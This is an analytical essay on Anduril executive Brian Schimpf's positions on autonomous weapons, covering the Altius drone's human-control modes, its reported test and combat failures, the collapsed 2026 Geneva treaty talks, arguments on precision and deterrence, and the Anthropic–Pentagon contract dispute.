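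In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, he authorized his men to fire on what every source of information indicated was the enemy. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the information, but he would not let it make the decision. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling these apart requires an understanding of intent that computers lack.

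His story is weak evidence that people choose targets better, since a person chose wrongly. It is better evidence that someone should take responsibility for the decision, as he did immediately over the radio. He also goes further than he can show when he calls the gap for machines structural, since software has kept improving at tasks people once thought required understanding. But nobody has publicly shown that a weapon can reliably make the judgment about the child, and an army shouldn't field one on the assumption that it will learn.

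Schimpf partly agrees, since he also expects machines to remain limited in judging consequences. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them, so the two differ little over ship searches or incoming drones. Schimpf's airfield case is harder because there are mechanics, drivers and perhaps prisoners on the ground. He keeps a person in that mission, but that person is looking at a screen, possibly for seconds, whereas Scharre's team watched the girl directly. Keeping a person in the process preserves the soldier's judgment only if that person can see enough and has enough time to use it.

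### What the Altius can do, and who said so

The Altius, a tube-launched drone that can carry a warhead of up to 30 pounds, is the best-documented case of an Anduril weapon that could fall into more than one of the Pentagon's classes. Tan writes that it can carry out a whole mission by itself and that Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But Tan adds that, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's CEO, the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use.

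Schimpf was the CEO in 2023, but the closest match for this remark comes from Trae Stephens, another co-founder. In February 2023, the journalist Kara Swisher asked Stephens whether a person decides when the Altius strikes. "Yeah, absolutely," he said in Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023). "You want a human in the loop on these decisions." He described an operator who sees the target and then switches the drone from surveillance to attack. The notes to the full episode, On with Kara Swisher's *Welcome to AI Warfare* (2023), list Stephens as executive chairman.

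Tan may have confused the two men, or may have meant an interview Schimpf gave. Schimpf appeared in June 2023 on No Priors' *AI & Defense Technology with Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf*. The Ringer's published excerpt of his May 2023 conversation with Derek Thompson does not mention the Altius. Crediting the statement to Stephens is safer for now.

Schimpf did address the general point a year later, in NPR's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024). He said AI weapons are "not about taking humans out of the loop" and called that the wrong ethical framework. He wanted to make human decision-makers more effective and accountable. In the same report, Palmer Luckey said the Altius drone has "a brain on it" that can look for targets, identify them and fly into them. NPR explained that a user can program it before takeoff to search for Russian tanks, and that it then needs no guidance.

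Jamming makes the two descriptions hard to combine. Russian jammers cut the link between drone and operator, and without the link the operator can't approve a strike. This is a large part of the case for autonomy in Ukraine. If the operator selects a target while the link still works and lets the drone finish the attack, the drone is semi-autonomous. Tan describes Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields in roughly these terms. But if the operator launches the drone to hit any tank it finds, the drone is autonomous, and the only human in the loop is the person who programmed it. That is much less human control than Stephens promised, though none of this shows that anyone has used the Altius that way.

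Other Anduril staff have also blurred the terms. Asked how uncrewed fighters would avoid hitting friendly aircraft, Anduril's Jason Levin promised a "human on the loop" who can "make final decisions on which targets to engage", according to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, but that describes a human in the loop. It would be clearer to ask what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. The operator is in the loop if it holds fire, and at most on the loop if it fires.

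### A line that policy can move

For a weapon like the Altius, which decisions the machine makes can depend on a setting. Schimpf told George he does not want a design that "precludes more advanced forms" of automation, so the limit on what a machine may decide would come from policy rather than the hardware.

There is a good military case for adjustable settings. If an enemy jams every link or attacks too fast for people to respond, a force that can loosen its settings is better off than one that needs new weapons. A drone physically unable to attack without live approval could not attack under heavy jamming.

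The drawback is that a limit set by policy is easiest to remove when it matters most. Commanders who are losing will want to change the setting, and outsiders may not be able to tell if they do. The directive requires new approval for such a change, but a senior official can waive the review in urgent cases. So promises about how Anduril's weapons work today are weak evidence of how a military will use them in a long war.

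Schimpf expects the limit to loosen as trust grows, but he has not said how much evidence that trust should require. Even 300 independent tests without a targeting error would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that a weapon's true error rate is below about 1 percent. That conclusion applies only when the conditions and the enemy's behavior are like those in the tests, and a substantial software change weakens it.

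### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

Anduril's record so far gives reason for caution. In November 2025, Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests that month. One fell 8,000 feet to the ground after a plane released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the other spiraled down in a separate test. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including former Anduril staff and military officials, and found that some of Anduril's drones fell short of the company's claims of battlefield readiness. In March 2025, Luckey had said that Altius drones had destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets.

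The reports from Ukraine are more serious, because they concern combat. According to Garfinkle, the Altius and other Anduril drones reportedly crashed, missed targets or struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Anduril says Ukraine still uses the Altius. Schimpf conceded to Garfinkle that it did not match Ukraine's needs. He said Anduril designed it to launch from aircraft, while Ukraine needed a cheap drone that could be mass-produced and launched from the ground. His account does not explain why the drones reportedly missed targets.

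Schimpf was more combative with Semafor in December 2025, saying that established contractors were "fighting dirty", while his company defended the incidents as trial and error. Rivals may well have been glad to spread bad news, but Reuters got its account of the crashes from an Air Force test summary. The trial-and-error defense is stronger than the complaint about rivals, because tests exist to find faults and a company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing too little. That defense is less convincing for drones already being used in war.

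A crash does not show that a weapon would pick the wrong target, and some failures are reassuring. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* relays a Wall Street Journal report that more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice were automatically idled in May 2025 because they had not followed their instructions. Stopping is bad for the mission but much safer than carrying on. A missed target is more dangerous because the warhead lands somewhere the operator didn't choose.

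Schimpf's case for holding commanders responsible depends on weapons being predictable, but he told Garfinkle in 2026 that even after some iteration, defense hardware "may work for a while until it doesn't". He told NPR that, by Ukrainian estimates, a drone typically stays useful for about four weeks before it needs adapting. A commander in Ukraine may therefore have to decide how far to trust a new version before anyone has had time to test it much.

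## How does Schimpf answer calls to ban lethal autonomous weapons?

Most people who campaign for a "ban" on autonomous weapons want to prohibit some of them and regulate the rest. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. His proposed treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and would regulate all the others.

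The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, published a more detailed proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. For example, they might be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, for a set time and in a set area, away from civilians, with a person able to step in and switch them off.

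Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups launched in 2013, wants similar prohibitions and a rule that weapons stay under "meaningful human control". It also argues on moral grounds that a machine that picks out a person to kill from sensor data treats that person as an object, regardless of how often such machines make mistakes.

The Red Cross proposal would forbid only some of what Schimpf has described. It would allow software that shoots down attacking drones, within limits, because the targets are not people. It would also allow the drones in his airfield example, because they are only semi-autonomous. It would forbid drones that hunt individual soldiers and weapons that are too unpredictable, though Schimpf says he wants predictable weapons too. His position conflicts with the proposal mostly over future weapons. He wants designs that leave room for more autonomy as trust grows,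 but a treaty would rule out some of that autonomy however good the software became.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

The parties held a review conference from November 16, 2026. Halfway through the week, 98 countries favored binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The talks collapsed on November 21 after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*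 (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of a binding treaty.

The conference settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), says a group of experts will keep drafting until 2028, past Guterres's 2026 target for a treaty, and will recommend whether the text should be binding.

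Countries that want a treaty could still negotiate one elsewhere. Canada and its allies did this with landmines in 1997, after the same convention produced only partial restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not bind the Pentagon, Anduril's main customer, though it could affect sales to allies that signed.

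### Has Schimpf addressed a treaty?

Schimpf has made no known public statement about the UN talks, the Red Cross proposal or a treaty ban, but one can infer an answer to a ban from his case against restricting development. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, he argued that rivals would not heed "calls to pause" and that law should govern how militaries use weapons, not how companies develop them. He may not have been thinking of a treaty. Earlier that year, a widely publicized open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months, and people often called that proposal a "pause".

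A few weeks later, at a summit held by a16z, he also said that China was investing in similar technologies and that it was "absolutely critical" for the United States to lead in "establishing norms, establishing ethics".

This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone. If it stopped and China didn't, it would have a weaker military and China would still have the weapons. A treaty would bind China too, but only if China joined and complied. Compliance would be hard to check because inspectors can't verify a software setting as easily as they can count missile silos, and a government could change the setting on the first day of a war.

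The recent history of the landmine treaty also supports Schimpf's position. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left it since 2025 because they feared an attack by Russia, which borders all five and never joined. But by then members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so the treaty achieved a lot without the largest military powers.

The failure in Geneva supports Schimpf's position less than it seems to, because the United States also opposed a binding treaty. Russia refused, as he might have predicted, but nobody has tested whether Russia or China would hold out against a treaty that the United States supported. If Schimpf wants the United States to establish norms, a treaty is one of the usual ways to do it. He could reply that countries listen most to whoever already has the technology, much as Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on missiles that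 both had built. That's plausible, but it supports signing a treaty later, and he hasn't said what should happen before then.

### Use or development?

There are practical reasons to regulate the use of autonomous weapons without restricting their development. Software that recognizes tanks can let a drone attack without human approval, but it can also warn a pilot that a supposed tank is an ambulance. A ban on developing the software would prevent both uses. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that don't distinguish them from soldiers, whatever the weapon. Horowitz argues in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that US law and policy also already require human responsibility for the use of force. He is more worried about generals trusting their dashboards too much than about killer drones.

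Yet the Pentagon starts senior review before a weapon enters formal development, rather than waiting until it is in use. Schimpf praised the Pentagon's rules and testing in the same Senate statement, so he presumably accepts some control at this stage. His view makes more sense if he opposes blanket bans rather than every rule about development.

Governments have also agreed to blanket prohibitions before. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. It partly fits Schimpf's distinction, because it prohibits using or transferring the lasers and does not mention developing them. But it doesn't let a commander decide case by case whether blinding someone is justified. It also seems to have discouraged development, since there is little point in building a weapon nobody may use. The Pentagon canceled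 a portable laser program that autumn. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, because the protocol covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. A rule against weapons designed to hunt people could likewise allow other military AI.

The landmine treaty goes further and bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling antipersonnel mines, as well as using them. It is the clearest counterexample to Schimpf's principle, although the United States never joined the treaty.

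In 2018, China took almost the same position as Schimpf when its diplomats said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. China also defined these weapons as machines that nobody could switch off once started, a definition so narrow that hardly any real weapon would meet it. A ban on use alone works best when breaking it would take time, but an army that has built and stored a weapon can start using it within hours, and with software it might take minutes. An American planner would therefore take little comfort from a Chinese promise not to use such weapons, and other countries have the same reason to doubt an American promise.

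### Is AI more precise, and is it wrong to withhold it?

Schimpf told Thompson in 2023 that "war will happen for better or for worse" and that technology can make force more intelligent, more proportionate and more limited. According to Garfinkle, Schimpf imagines future wars involving the "destruction of infrastructure, not killing".

Better aim has often saved civilians. Bombers in the Second World War destroyed whole districts to hit one factory, while a guided missile can now hit a single building. But a perfectly aimed missile can still be disproportionate in law, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It can also accurately hit the wrong building, as the Tomahawks did at the school in Minab. Attacks on infrastructure can harm civilians too, since hospitals need electricity and towns need clean water.

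Cheap, precise weapons may also lead to more attacks. Suppose AI cuts the average number of civilians killed per strike from two to one. If an army then carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. Schimpf could answer that an army with better weapons might win sooner and need fewer strikes overall. That may be true in some wars, but he told George that AI would let people operate "at a much larger scale, with much higher precision", and the larger scale could cancel out the benefit of the precision.

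In the same interview he said, "To me, it is unethical to not apply these technologies to these problems." He reasoned that decisions about war are so important that the people making them should have the best tools, and that the best engineers should help. This assumes the tools work. A doctor would be wrong to withhold a drug that saves lives, but also wrong to hand out an untested one. The assumption matters for his own company, Anduril, whose Altius reportedly missed targets in Ukraine. He could reply that engineers can't find out whether a weapon works without building it. That is a fair defense of developing a weapon, but not of sending it to war before there is evidence that it works.

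Luckey makes the point more bluntly. *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), which gets his job wrong in the headline, quotes him as saying there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology". In TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, he gives the example of a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor.

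If an army is going to lay mines anyway, it should certainly prefer the kind that spares the bus. But the landmine treaty prohibits mines that a person sets off, not those meant for armored vehicles. The Red Cross might allow Luckey's smarter mine, within limits, because it would attack tanks. In the 1990s, governments also had a smarter option for mines that kill people on foot, since the United States favored mines that destroy themselves after a set time. The treaty's negotiators banned those too, because they were comparing a smart mine with no mine, while Luckey compares it with a dumb one. Which comparison is right depends on what armies would do without the new weapon, and for autonomous drones the alternative might be artillery, a piloted aircraft or no attack.

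None of this answers the moral objection from Stop Killer Robots, which would apply even to a drone that never hit the wrong person. Schimpf has no known reply. One possible reply is that artillery also kills people whom nobody has looked at, and few consider it uniquely degrading. A campaigner might answer that a gunner chose to fire at those people, in that place, while a weapon that finds its own targets chooses whom to attack after the human has finished. This will not convince someone who thinks Schimpf's commander has made a real decision by drawing an area on a map.

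### Do autonomous weapons prevent wars?

Schimpf argues for deterring aggression by making it "unwinnable", as he put it to Thompson. If a country has enough cheap drones and missiles to destroy an invasion fleet, its neighbor may never invade. He also told George that autonomous systems keep American troops out of danger and let allies defend themselves. He argued that an enemy would take American threats more seriously if Washington could say, "I've reduced my political cost of engaging on these things."

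Much of this argument supports having many weapons, whether or not they choose their own targets. Schimpf said the United States typically runs out of key munitions in about eight days in war games, and he thinks the capacity to keep fighting would be one of the best deterrents. Missiles aimed by people would also add to that capacity. Autonomy adds most under heavy jamming, because drones that return to base when they lose contact would do little to deter an attacker.

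The lower political risk could also make war more likely. A president who wouldn't risk pilots to bomb a militia camp might send drones. When the United States can use force with less risk, its threats become more believable, but it is also more tempted to carry out attacks it would otherwise have skipped. Senator Gallego raised a similar worry about taking humans out of the decision. Schimpf did not mention this side of the argument to George, though he said that leaders use force when "the cost is worth it". He was talking about bad actors such as Vladimir Putin, but the same calculation applies to any government.

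One reply is that drones can make escalation less likely, and there is some evidence for this. In "Wargame of Drones" (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had military officers play through crises and found that they responded with more restraint when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. So drones may make governments quicker to start a confrontation but slower to escalate it. In both cases, however, the drones were remotely controlled by people.

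Both sides could lose that control if their weapons react by themselves. Scharre asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" He said there were no good answers. In *Army of None* he compares the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. Nobody can halt both armies in a war the way stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast.

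The argument from deterrence is therefore most convincing for weapons that mainly help a defender. Garfinkle reports that Schimpf plans to sell Altius drones in large numbers to Taiwan, where they could sink landing craft without American troops. They would do much less to help anyone invade China. The argument is less convincing for long-range weapons such as the Barracuda missile, which an attacker would also find useful. A treaty could try to treat defensive and offensive weapons differently, but the same missile can hit a ship in an invasion fleet or a port in a surprise attack.

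### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried in early 2026 to restrict military use of its AI model, Claude, by contract. AEI, a Washington think tank, traces the dispute to a January 9 memo requiring Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. After negotiations broke down, Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply chain risk or force it to cooperate.

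Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, report that the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI in those ways. O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*, recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the day before the deadline. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not ask for a permanent ban and allowed that such weapons might one day be important for national defense.

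The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he had come to see the company's restrictions as an irrational obstacle, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* that a federal judge halted the designation in late March and called the Pentagon's actions "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

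Anthropic's restriction applied to use, the stage at which Schimpf wants rules, but he wants those rules set by law rather than by a company. The Pentagon's phrase "any lawful use" sounds close to his position, but it would allow a great deal because no US law prohibits fully autonomous weapons. Relying on the law protects people only where the law sets limits, so someone who rejects both a treaty and restrictions by suppliers has more reason to say what the law should forbid.

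Luckey backed the blacklisting and told Axios he would have gone further (*Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026). Brose also criticized Anthropic. No comment by Schimpf on the dispute has surfaced, and he may not agree with his colleagues on every point. In January 2025 he told George he was "incredibly proud" of OpenAI, Anduril's partner in counter-drone work, for agreeing to help with national security and promising to do it responsibly. When Anthropic's deadline came a year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines.
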